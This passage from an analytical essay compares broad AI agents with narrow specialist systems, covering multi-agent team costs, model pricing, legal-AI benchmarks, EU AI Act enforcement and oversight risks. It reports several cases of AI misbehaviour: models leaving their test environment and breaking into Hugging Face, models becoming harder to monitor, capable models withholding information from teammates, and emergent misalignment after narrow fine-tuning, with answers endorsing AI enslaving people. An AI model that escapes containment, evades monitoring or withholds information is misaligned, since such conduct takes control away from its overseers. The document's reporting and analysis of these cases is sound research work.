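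In general, to beat a single agent, the team needs α to exceed *b* to the power β and a budget large enough to cover its messages. Since α can never exceed the square root of *b*, a single agent with a β of 0.5 or more outperforms any team of this kind. The last quantity is the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. A node with a 10,000-token window can read only twenty 500-token messages, so larger teams need more layers. Without that limit, one node that read everything would do at least as well as any tree.

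Liu and colleagues tested the theory only in simulations that share its assumptions. The theory also describes agents that all vote on the same question, rather than specialists who each do part of a job. But it suggests one advantage of mixed teams, because models with different training may make different mistakes, which would lower ρ.

### Adding more agents

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) measured how token use changes as a team of agents grows. Teams of 1 to 32 copies of a Kimi model built web applications, working in fixed roles such as architect and engineer. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members, then rose.

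Wu and colleagues call eight agents the empirical optimum, but total token use rose with every increase in team size, so a single agent used the fewest tokens. They didn't measure how team size affected the quality of the applications, and their token counts don't separate messages between agents from other work.

The structure of a team limits the number of connections between agents. If every agent can talk to every other, *n* agents have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links, which is 28 for eight agents and 496 for 32. If the agents talk only to a coordinator, which is one of the *n*, there are *n* − 1 links, which is 7 for eight agents and 31 for 32. A team with a coordinator completed 85.7% of the required features in five applications, compared with 82.0% for Claude Code as a single agent. The team used about the same number of tokens but took 34% longer.

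Kim and colleagues estimate that in teams of more than three or four agents, each agent has too little room to reason. That limit isn't firm, since Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven in their tests.

### Teams of different models

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) studied teams of four different models, such as versions of Claude and GPT. The models discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. On five benchmarks, the teams scored 6.3 to 41.1% below their best member. This is a demanding comparison because the best member could change from one question to the next.

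Another of their tests avoids this problem. Teams ranked 15 objects by their usefulness after a fire at sea, and only one agent had the official expert's reasoning. Even when the researchers told the team which agent this was, the team did much worse than that agent alone. The agents tended to compromise between the informed agent's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did worse. But these teams had no manager or assigned roles, and a system that gave the informed agent the final decision would avoid such compromises.

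Kim and colleagues also tried 13 teams that mixed stronger and weaker general models. Centralised mixed teams averaged 12.6 percentage points below teams of only the stronger model, while decentralised mixed teams averaged 2 points above.

These teams used only general-purpose models. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) tested a team that included a specialist model. The task was to write programs and prove them correct. Working alone, GPT-5 solved 64.6% of the problems, with up to 16 separate attempts at each. A team of GPT-5 agents that divided each proof into smaller goals solved 57.7%. A team that combined GPT-5 with Goedel Prover, a specialist in proofs, solved 40.7%, although it could launch four times as many agents as the all-GPT-5 team.

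Of the four general models that Gloeckle and colleagues tested both alone and as a team, only Gemini 3 Pro did better as a team. This work ought to suit a team, since agents can prove the smaller goals in parallel and a program checks every proof. The specialist's poor result shows that adding a specialist doesn't guarantee an improvement, but it is a single comparison, and Goedel Prover may have been worse than GPT-5 at these proofs.

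### Which work to divide

The evidence favours dividing work when its parts are largely independent and agents can report their findings briefly, as in the finance questions. Division also helps if someone can check the reports, or if there is more material than one agent can use well. It does most harm when each step depends on the last, as in PlanCraft. On such work, narrow systems could replace a broad agent only if each specialist's advantage at its part were greater than what the team loses in combining the parts. Putting the specialists' skills into one model avoids messages between agents, and in Liang and colleagues' experiments very little skill was lost.

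Teamwork will probably help less on any given task as single models get stronger, but the gain depends on how good the model is at that particular task. Kim and colleagues tested three newer models with the same general ability score on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team. Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. As models improve, people will also give them harder jobs, and a single agent may again do badly enough on those for a team to help.

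More capable models don't necessarily cooperate better. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, groups of OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result, while groups of the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though sharing it would not have disadvantaged them.

*The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving* (2026) describes having several models collaborate, then distilling the results back into each one. The individual models improved by 8.0% on average, and each still cost only as much to run as a single model. Where this works, a developer could pay for coordination during training and then sell a single agent.

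## Which way prices and markets push

Firms have to choose between keeping work together and dividing it among specialists. The economist Robin Hanson sees the same choice in the dispute between Drexler and the critics who expect one broad agent to outcompete specialist systems.

### Lumpy tasks

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson observes that both sides of the debate agree that it is harder to see and control what happens inside a service than what passes between services. They disagree about efficiency. Hanson uses "lump" to mean a group of tasks that are much cheaper to do together. If most lumps are small, narrow services can compete, but if planning, writing and programming belong to one big lump, a firm that splits them will lose to one that keeps them together.

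Economists call the corresponding choice for a firm "make or buy". A carmaker can make its own doors or buy them from a supplier. According to Hanson, firms do better to make what needs close coordination with their main decisions, or what they can't easily specify in a contract. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. By this test, translation is easy to buy, and an essay like Ngo's is much harder.

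Marx and Engels expected a few giant firms to take over the economy, but most scholars no longer expect this, even in unregulated markets. Hanson thinks people who predict one all-purpose agent ignore this history and forget how much internal structure large software systems need. The comparison has a weakness, because the number of firms doesn't determine the number of models. One company can run a hundred specialists, and a thousand competing companies can rent the same generalist. A generalist can also have a lot of internal structure, as a mixture-of-experts model does.

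The size of the lumps depends on what coordination costs. Adam Smith thought that the size of the market limits specialisation, but Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, a reprint of their 1992 paper, argue that the cost of coordinating specialists usually limits it first. In their model, *n* workers divide a job equally, and the net output of each worker is:

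*y = B(H, n) − C(n)*

B is a worker's output before coordination costs. It rises with team size, *n*, because each worker in a larger team practises fewer tasks, and with workers' general knowledge, H. C is the coordination cost per worker. The best team size is the one at which adding another member would raise C as much as B.

Suppose B is 10√n and C is *n*. Output per worker is 9 for someone working alone, peaks at 25 in a team of 25, and falls to zero in a team of 100. If coordination costs double, the best team has about 6 members. If instead more general knowledge raises B by a fifth, the best team has 36.

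Becker and Murphy give the example of pediatricians, most of whom don't specialise in a single childhood disease because parents often don't know what is wrong and would have to visit several specialists. Liver disease and cancer are exceptions because treating them takes so much knowledge. Someone with a question for an AI system can also be unsure which specialist system to ask.

Becker and Murphy's model fits people better than software. Each worker has limited time to learn and has to learn separately. A developer can train an AI model once and then copy it, so it pays for a generalist's longer training only once, and specialising saves less. But coordinating specialist programs may also cost less. Becker and Murphy attribute much of the cost of coordination to shirking and to workers who hold out for a bigger share. Those problems should matter less among programs with one owner, though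 misunderstandings and lost information would remain.

Becker and Murphy also conclude that more general knowledge leads to more specialisation, because they assume it makes learning a special skill more productive. Drexler's "Generality facilitates specialization" is much the same idea. With AI, however, general ability can also replace special training, as when OpenAI's o3 beat the specialist o1-ioi. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

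### When a specialist pays for itself

For a buyer, a specialist that does the job equally well is worth having if:

*saving per task × number of tasks > cost of building and renewing it*

Suppose a company has 10,000 tasks a month. A general model costs $1 a task, while a specialist costs $60,000 to build and 10 cents a task to run. Over a year the specialist would save $108,000 in running costs, so it looks like a good investment.

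That calculation assumes the general model's price stays constant. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates a fall of about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. At Roodman's rate, a company that kept switching to the cheapest adequate general model would pay 53 cents a task in the second quarter, 28 in the third and 15 in the fourth. The specialist would then save only about $47,000 in its first year, less than it cost to build. By the start of the second year, the general model would cost 8 cents a task, less than the specialist.

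This is somewhat unfair to the specialist, because its running costs would probably fall too as hardware and software improved. Its owner could also pay to retrain it from a newer base model. At 100,000 tasks a month, the first year's saving would be about $470,000, enough for several rebuilds. A specialist therefore needs either high volume or a large lead, and the lead may not last. Composer 2.5 lost its price advantage within about six months.

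### Trying the cheap model first

A company can also send every request to a cheap model and pass on only the failures. If the cheap model costs c_s per request, the expensive one costs c_g, and the company passes on a share *p* of requests, this saves money when:

*c_s + p·c_g < c_g*, or equivalently *p < 1 − c_s ÷ c_g*

Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, reported that mid-tier models offered 90% of the capability of flagship models at a sixth of the cost. At that ratio, trying the cheaper model first saves money as long as *p*, the share of requests passed on to the flagship, stays below 5/6. If the models cost 10 and 60 cents per request and the company passes on 30% of requests, the average cost is 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 28 cents, less than half the cost of using the flagship for everything. If the cheaper model failed on 80% of requests,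 the average would be 58 cents, still slightly less than using the flagship alone.

The difficulty is noticing the failures. Suppose each check costs *v*, a share *m* of requests end in a mistake that the check misses, and each such mistake costs L. If we assume for simplicity that the expensive model makes no mistakes, the rule becomes:

*c_s + v + p·c_g + m·L < c_g*

Suppose a check costs 2 cents, flags 25% of answers (some of them wrongly) and misses mistakes in 5% of all answers. Before counting the missed mistakes, a request costs 10 + 2 + 15 = 27 cents, a saving of 33 cents. But the saving disappears if a missed mistake costs $6.60 or more. A mistake in sorting emails might cost less than that, but Zellinger and Thomson put the cost of a mistake in medical notes at probably over $100.

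A cheap model that fails more often could still be the better one to try first if its failures are easy to notice. Fronset's *When to Escalate From the Small Model* (2026) reports that on one classification task, Qwen 3.7 Plus failed mostly by answering too tersely, which is visible, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 failed mostly by choosing the wrong class, which may go unnoticed. Programmers have compilers and tests to catch mistakes, but *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) describes AI agents in insurance whose mistakes are discovered only later, through financial losses or delays in approving patients' care.

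The saving also depends on how many requests are hard. LiteLLM, which makes routing software, simulated a router that chose among three Claude models and compared its cost with that of sending everything to Claude Opus 5. According to LiteLLM, the router saved 65% on general consumer chats but only 20% on requests full of code, because it sent over half of those to Opus. The simulation didn't measure the quality of the answers.

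*Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, December 2026) describes an experiment on a banking benchmark. The experiment adapted the instructions to each model, since the same prompt can cause different failures in different models, and one version also sent difficult situations to a larger model. The costs exclude developers' time, and the method requires a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. If a frontier run cost 50 cents, the method would save 46.5 cents per run, and a company that spent $20,000 on developers' time would need about 43,000 runs to recover it.

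### A test on legal work

Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, has tried most of these options. Fireworks AI ran 100 tasks from Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, each of which asks for a finished piece of legal work and counts as passed only if the work meets every criterion on an expert's list. The last column divides the cost of the run by the number of passes:

| System | Tasks passed | Cost of 100 tasks | Cost per pass |
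|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (general) | 14 | $954 | $68.14 |
| GPT-5.5 (general) | 11 | $560 | $50.91 |
| GLM 5.1 (general, open) | 12 | $121 | $10.08 |
| GLM 5.1, with Opus 4.7 as adviser | 18 | $368 | $20.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 (general, open) | 11 | $75 | $6.82 |
| Kimi K2.6, fine-tuned on legal tasks (specialist) | 15 | $84 | $5.60 |

In the combined system, GLM did most of the work and determined when to call Opus for help, averaging 0.83 calls per task. Fireworks AI emphasises that this system passed more tasks than Opus alone at 39% of the cost. Because GLM kept control throughout, Opus advised on uncertain steps instead of restarting the task.

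Most of the possible saving comes from replacing Opus with Kimi, another general model, which cuts the cost per pass by about $61. Specialising Kimi through fine-tuning cuts it by only another $1.22. Fine-tuning raised the number of passes from 11 to 15, but with only 100 tasks, that gain could easily be luck, and so could the combined system's lead over Opus. Fireworks AI also earns money from training and hosting open models. Every system failed at least 82 of the 100 tasks, so a lawyer would have to check all the work, which would cost far more than the $9.54 per task spent on Opus.

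Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS* reports that Harvey scrapped the specialist legal model it had built after general models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic beat it on Harvey's own earlier benchmark. In 2025 Harvey added general models from Anthropic and Google to its product and began routing requests among them automatically.

It has since returned to specialists. Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* describes a model built on GLM 5.1 that met a larger share of the benchmark's criteria than Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Harvey then built another model, Tenet, on the newer Kimi K3. Harvey says Tenet passed almost twice as many of the benchmark's held-out tasks as Kimi K3. Training Tenet took about 150 NVIDIA B300 processors for two months.

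That is about 216,000 processor-hours. Assuming $5 an hour, the run cost about $1.1 million, not counting the legal experts who helped create the training data. Harvey hasn't said what Tenet saves per task, but the earlier prices suggest that whether a specialist looks like a bargain depends heavily on which generalist it is measured against. The fine-tuned Kimi cost $8.70 less per task than Opus and 37 cents less than GLM 5.1. At those savings, a $1.1 million model would pay for itself after about 124,000 tasks compared with Opus, or about 2.9 million compared with GLM 5.1.

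Specialists do best at narrow jobs with very high volume. Harvey's customers can ask the same questions of up to 10,000 documents at once and get the answers in a table. Harvey trained a version of GLM-5.2 for this job, and it beat the strongest rival models by 3.6 points on answers and 12.1 on citations, at about a tenth of the cost per table cell. Some of that saving presumably comes from GLM's low price, but the higher quality is evidence for specialisation.

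### What companies switched to in 2026

In early 2026 some technology companies encouraged employees to use as many tokens as possible. By July many were trying to cut back, according to ABC News' *AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026), an Associated Press story. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, said that clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. A company with 20,000 developers who each used $200 of tokens a month would spend $4 million a month. Wang also said that many users chose Claude Opus for everything, even emails. The story describes a search for tools that send easy requests to cheaper models.

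The cheaper models were mostly general ones. *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026) reported in June that firms were turning to Chinese and open-source models to stretch their budgets. Large developers then cut their prices. On July 30, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its small general model, by 80%, from $1 to 20 cents per million input tokens. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) points out that without the cut, Luna would have done worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost.

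Prices fell further in September. Mills (2026) reports in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* that GPT-6 Sol and Luna cost top business customers 50% less than the previous versions, and that Anthropic said Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. DeepSeek's cheap V4.1 Flash became the most used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. Mills also cites a Citadel Securities analysis, which found that lower prices were increasing use so much that total spending on AI was still rising. Greater use spreads the cost of a custom specialist model over more tasks, but cheaper generalists reduce how much it saves.

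All this is good evidence against paying for the most capable model on every request, but only weak evidence for specialists, because a company that switches from Opus to DeepSeek is still using a generalist.

Better instructions can also change the comparison. In Microsoft's upgrade test, a migration skill raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 76% to 97% but left GPT-6 Astra at 93%, so Sonnet overtook it. However, the skill made both models more than seven times as expensive to run, and Sonnet with the skill cost $12.71 a run, compared with $8.59 for Astra without it. Each configuration had only five runs. Still, the test suggests that a company may get much of what it wants from a specialist by writing good guidance for a general model, though at a higher running cost.

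Some evidence also supports pairing specialists with a stronger fallback. Microsoft AI's *Optimizing the frontier* describes MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a small security model tuned for one of the company's products and meant to handle up to 90% of that product's tasks. Microsoft reports that the whole system beat Anthropic's Mythos by 12 points on a security benchmark at half the cost. The result covers both the model and the software around it, so it doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

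### Who actually uses specialists?

Price data don't show how often companies choose a specialist, but *Measuring Agents in Production* offers some evidence. It surveyed 86 deployed systems and studied 20 in depth. Fourteen of those 20 ran on off-the-shelf models with no further training. Four of the five teams that used supervised fine-tuning combined the tuned model with off-the-shelf ones, and only one team used a model trained by reinforcement learning.

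Yet most of the agents had narrow jobs. Sixteen of the 20 followed a workflow people had laid out in advance. One, which helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment, always checks coverage, then medical necessity, then risks. So these companies typically bought a general model and restricted what it did. OpenAI (2025) similarly reports that 20% of messages in its enterprise version of ChatGPT went through Custom GPTs or Projects, which set up the general model for a particular purpose.

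Two teams said they avoided further training because general models already met their needs. Others said that training takes a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it whenever the base model changed. But this was before the budget pressure of 2026. The teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, and considered running costs negligible compared with the pay of doctors and senior engineers. Teams were more willing to train models when volume or speed mattered more. One team with a heavy workload fine-tuned an open model on its own processors, and three of the four teams with strict time limits also adapted their models' weights.

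Other usage data are harder to interpret. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter and found that models with 15 to 70 billion parameters gained users while smaller ones lost share. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* objects that companies often run small models on their own machines, where OpenRouter can't count them. Many specialist models would be missing from the data for the same reason. Sacra's later *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* estimates that Chinese open models account for more than half of use on the site, and the leading ones are general.

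Surveys of spending have a different limitation, as they may not show whether a product contains a generalist or a specialist model. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm, found that companies bought 76% of their AI applications ready-made, up from 53% a year earlier. In Hanson's terms, they had moved from making to buying. The Decoder reports that in a survey of 100 large companies by a16z, an investor in OpenAI, 78% used OpenAI's models in production and a few providers received most of the spending. Overall, the data suggest that specialists trained for one job are a minority, though probably a larger one than published figures show.

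### What pulls work towards one agent

Most of the cost of running an AI agent comes from the model's input, which at each step includes the agent's instructions, the conversation so far and the latest results from its tools. *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026) cites figures that attribute about 85% of the cost of a typical session to this input. When several agents share a job, each has to process some of the same material.

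Providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, because they can cache the results, but a different model can't use that cache. At the prices Woolf lists, GPT-5.6 Sol could reread an agent's history of 100,000 tokens from its cache for 5 cents. Having the smaller Luna read the same history would have cost 10 cents at Luna's original price, but only 2 cents after the price cut. Shared context therefore favours staying with one model when prices are fairly close, and matters much less when they are far apart. Mane treats the cost of reading as a reason to switch, and recommends sending routine steps to cheaper models.

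Using one model also saves people work. Microsoft argues that a team may be better off paying 2 cents more per task for a single default model than choosing the best model for each kind of job. Once a company has settled on a model, switching is harder, and a16z reports that it is becoming more so. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, some teams kept old models running because newer ones broke their prompts and tests. This difficulty favors whatever a company already uses, which can be a specialist but in most companies is a general model.

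Developers of general models can also spread their training costs over far more tasks. A general model that costs $1 billion to train and performs 100 billion tasks has to recover 1 cent per task, while a specialist that costs $1 million to train and performs 10 million tasks has to recover 10 cents. Open models weaken this advantage, since Harvey and Cursor could start from a general model that someone else had paid to train. They still had to pay for the specialised training, and pay for it again when a better base model appeared.

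### RAND's two economies

The most relevant estimate for a whole economy comes from the research organisation RAND. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) simulates growth from 2025 to 2045 in two imagined worlds. In Tool World, AI makes human workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI systems can do the work themselves, and people can make as many copies of them as computing power allows.

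Agent World's economy grows an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster, with a median of 2.6, and is about 3.6 times as large by 2045. A constant gap of 3.8 points would make it only about twice as large, so a few simulations with explosive growth probably raise the average a lot. The model also assumes that developers solve the safety problems of autonomous AI and that the transition costs little.

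Sytsma's model varies the autonomy of AI systems rather than their breadth, although Sytsma describes Tool World as a world of narrow systems and Agent World as one that may have general intelligence. Sytsma acknowledges that growth in Tool World is slower because it depends on the number of human workers. A large set of narrow systems that replaced those workers would remove the same limit. The result therefore bears on Gwern's argument that agents will outcompete tools, but not on whether each agent should be a generalist.

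Breadth could affect the model's results through one factor, the rate at which computing power turns into working AI agents. That rate is one of the two best predictors of the gap between the worlds. In the roughly 2% of simulations where Tool World grows faster, agents are inefficient and short of computing power. If generalists needed more computation than specialists for the same work, an economy that relied on them would get fewer agents from its processors and grow more slowly. Sytsma doesn't estimate how much more they would need.

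## What each outcome means for oversight and risk

Sytsma's estimates assume that developers make autonomous AI safe. How hard that will be depends partly on how many systems share the work and what they have in common. One broad agent could do most of the work, or many independently trained narrow tools could. Firms could also build many narrow agents from a few base models, as Harvey and Cursor do now.

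| | One broad agent | Independent narrow tools | Narrow agents from a few base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | One system, with a vast range of uses | Few uses per tool, but many tools | Few intended uses, plus whatever the base model can do |
| Visibility in use | Most of the work happens inside one model | People can read what passes between tools | The same, if the agents use readable messages |
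| Spread of failures | One flaw can affect every task | Most flaws stay in one tool, but errors can pass to the next | One inherited flaw can affect many agents |
| Responsibility | Mainly the developer and the firm using it | Each tool's maker, with disputes over joint failures | Split between the base model's developer, the firm that adapted it and the user |
| Withdrawal | One decision, which stops all the work | One tool at a time | One decision for a hosted base model, but downloaded copies remain |

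Independent tools are most realistic in work that involves little language, such as weather forecasting. In law and medicine, specialist systems usually start from a general model or are trained on a lot of general text.

### Testing a system that can do almost anything

A hospital that buys a broad agent to write billing codes also gets a system that can write software, give legal advice and explain chemistry. The hospital didn't ask for these extra abilities, and some of them could do harm. Testers can check a specialist billing tool's codes on a set of typical medical notes, but no test set covers everything people might ask of a broad agent, especially one that can operate other software.

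Testing a single system has advantages. If thousands of companies use the same agent, a few expert teams can study it for months, and finding a fault helps all its users. Thousands of separate tools would each get far less attention. This matters to regulators with few staff. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

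### How the EU regulates generality

The EU AI Act has one set of rules for uses of AI and another for general-purpose models. The rules for uses apply to both narrow and broad systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring. It also lists high-risk uses, such as marking exams and sorting job applications. The rules for major high-risk uses don't apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in physical products, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026).

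Obligations apply to general-purpose models whatever people use them for. Under the European Commission's rough test in its *General FAQ*, a model probably counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). By the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens, a model with 1 billion parameters would pass that threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Lang1, the hospital model of that size, was trained on 707 billion tokens, which is about 4% of the threshold.

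The threshold is only a guide. A model below it can count if it handles a wide range of tasks competently, and one above it may not count if it lacks that range, as in PYMNTS's example of a model that only transcribes speech.

Developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the first threshold, poses systemic risk. Its developer must then test the model against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the presumption implies, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency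 requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks.

These thresholds measure computation, which is easier to count than breadth. But they tell regulators little about what a model can do.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these obligations since August 2, 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, order a company to reduce risks and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. According to the European Commission, it can also have the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24. For models that were on the EU market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

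So far the EU AI Office depends heavily on what companies tell it. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter urging the EU to check developers' claims itself, because the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the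 office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Oversight of narrow tools falls mostly to national authorities, so a world of narrow tools would put more of the burden on them. These authorities may be even less prepared. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025.

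The EU also has to determine who is responsible under the Act for a specialist made from a general model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a model takes on a developer's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Even then, the firm has to document only its changes. Since fine-tuning doesn't normally change a model's size, a third of the computation means roughly a third of the tokens. For a Qwen-2.5 model, which was trained on 18 trillion tokens, that would be 6 trillion, far more than most firms use. Cursor would exceed the threshold with Composer 2.5, because Cursor's training used more than five times as much computation as the base model's. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means.

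### Limiting generality combined with autonomy

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would forbid AI systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent until developers can guarantee that people will stay in control of them. In *Engineering the future*, from Keep the Future Human, he argues that danger comes from combining these three properties. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general and AlphaGo is highly capable, but each has only one of the three to a high degree. Systems with two are more useful and riskier.

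Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide for other dangerous machines. The reason could be a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, such as that a person can always switch it off. People can already prove such things about short programs, and Aguirre hopes that AI will extend the method to much larger ones. But a proof covers only a property that someone has stated precisely, and it is much harder to state precisely what "does no serious harm" means than what "stops when told to" means.

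The argument applies only to systems that are both general and autonomous, so it leaves room for general systems that only answer questions and for autonomous systems that do one job. Gwern's economic argument suggests that owners would be under pressure to make the question-answering systems autonomous, because removing the person makes them faster. A limit would therefore need enforcement. *Keep the Future Human* proposes tracking the computation used for AI, capping it by law and in hardware, and holding developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems strictly liable, which means they pay for harm even if they weren't careless.

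A cap on computation would limit an AI's intelligence more directly than its breadth. It could still favour specialists, since Cui and colleagues found that generalists trailed specialists by more when the models were smaller. If that holds widely, a strict cap would put generalists at a greater disadvantage than they have today.

Aguirre thinks people would "lose surprisingly little" by doing without AGI, because scientists could use narrow tools that already outperform people at particular tasks. Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would take longer, but argues that people can still build the riskier systems later, once they know how to do it safely. How much people lose by waiting depends on how well the permitted systems can do the same work.

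### What narrow tools make visible

People can define a narrow system's task, test the system thoroughly and read its inputs and outputs. Drexler's services were meant to have this advantage, and Aguirre proposes a similar composite system in which no single part comes close to AGI. If one tool reads scans and another plans treatment, a doctor can check the first tool's report before the second uses it, and after a mistake the records show which tool went wrong.

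In a system built from specialist tools, every tool can pass its own tests while the combination fails. Suppose one tool reports a dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the next reads the figure as the total dose. Both work as their makers intended, but the patient gets a small fraction of the right amount. Testing the connections takes a lot of work, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of tools. The makers could also blame each other, unless a contract makes one company responsible for the whole system.

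A tool with a narrow task can still be dangerous, such as one that designs toxic molecules. Aguirre compares a risky but controllable tool to a chainsaw. Aguirre's composite system would be highly general, so having safe parts would not be enough to make it safe. Its benefit depends on people monitoring the messages between the parts, which gets harder as the number of messages grows.

### Narrow training can change behaviour broadly

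In 2025, Betley and colleagues showed that training a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. When they repeatedly asked it eight unrelated questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some that said AI should enslave people. This didn't happen when the requests in the training data explained that the flawed code was for a security class. The model had apparently learned something from the deception as well as from the code.

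Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour, caused by fine-tuning, where both the question and the content of the answer are outside the training field. If a model fine-tuned on insecure code answers a cooking question with insecure code, its behaviour would not meet the definition, because it has only repeated the habit it learned in training.

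The study tested eight open models and thirteen datasets that cause the effect, using the same procedure throughout and comparing the results with those of harmless fine-tuning. It measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, because two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways. One might give reckless advice while another lies, and a buyer who sees only the overall rate wouldn't know which to guard against.

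Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow fine-tuning shifted a model's internal activity in partly similar ways on the training questions and on unrelated ones, which may explain why the effect spreads. But the misalignment was uneven, and the model's activity before fine-tuning helped predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. Some of the misalignment therefore seems to depend on the base model, so specialists made from the same base could have similar weaknesses.

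The effect is real but less settled than the early results suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it while alternating harmful and corrective training, but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Earlier work had reported that a little corrective training quickly restores good behaviour, but most of that apparent recovery vanished once the paper controlled for answer length. A company that relies on a quick correction may therefore have fixed less than its tests suggest.

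These experiments show that testing a specialist only on its own job can miss changes in how it behaves on other tasks. They used data chosen to cause trouble, so they don't show that a law firm would corrupt a model by training it on good contracts. Under the EU's one-third guideline, most firms that fine-tune a model take on none of the obligations for general-purpose models, so that part of the Act doesn't require them to look for changes outside the specialist's job. The base model's developer will usually have run its own tests before the fine-tuning.

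Deleting a model's unwanted skills is difficult, but restricting its output is often easy. If the hospital's software accepts only valid billing codes, the model can still choose a wrong code, but it can't give a patient dangerous advice. This protection comes from the software around the model, so it would work equally well with a generalist.

### When a group of agents becomes general

A set of narrow agents might together be as capable as the single system that Aguirre wants to prevent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, calls this patchwork AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can perform any task that people routinely perform, and suggests that AGI may first appear in a network of agents that have complementary skills but are not individually AGIs.

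One example is a financial report produced by four agents. The first takes the request and divides the work. The second searches for news and company filings, the third extracts figures from the filings, and the fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results. None could have produced the report alone. Over time, agents could find new partners for new tasks, until the network could do almost any task.

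The argument for expecting this outcome is that the best general models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. Tomašev and colleagues add that even if the best models become much cheaper, specialised ones may still cost slightly less. Demand would then support a large variety of agents, along with software that distributes work among them.

Recent prices support only part of this argument. Companies did move to cheaper models in 2026, but mostly to general ones, and small general models soon undercut Composer 2.5. The argument also leaves out the cost of coordination, which could easily exceed a slight saving on price. However, a patchwork doesn't need specialist models, because copies of one general model can have different tools, data and permissions. These differences alone could enable a group to do things that no member could do by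 itself.

Tomašev and colleagues expect the pace at which patchwork AGI emerges to depend on how easily agents can work together. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, make this easier. The change could be gradual, or sudden if someone develops a better program for assigning tasks. People might also supply skills the agents lack. If agents set the goals and hired people only for small jobs, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the group as a weaker form of patchwork AGI.

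### Four layers of defence

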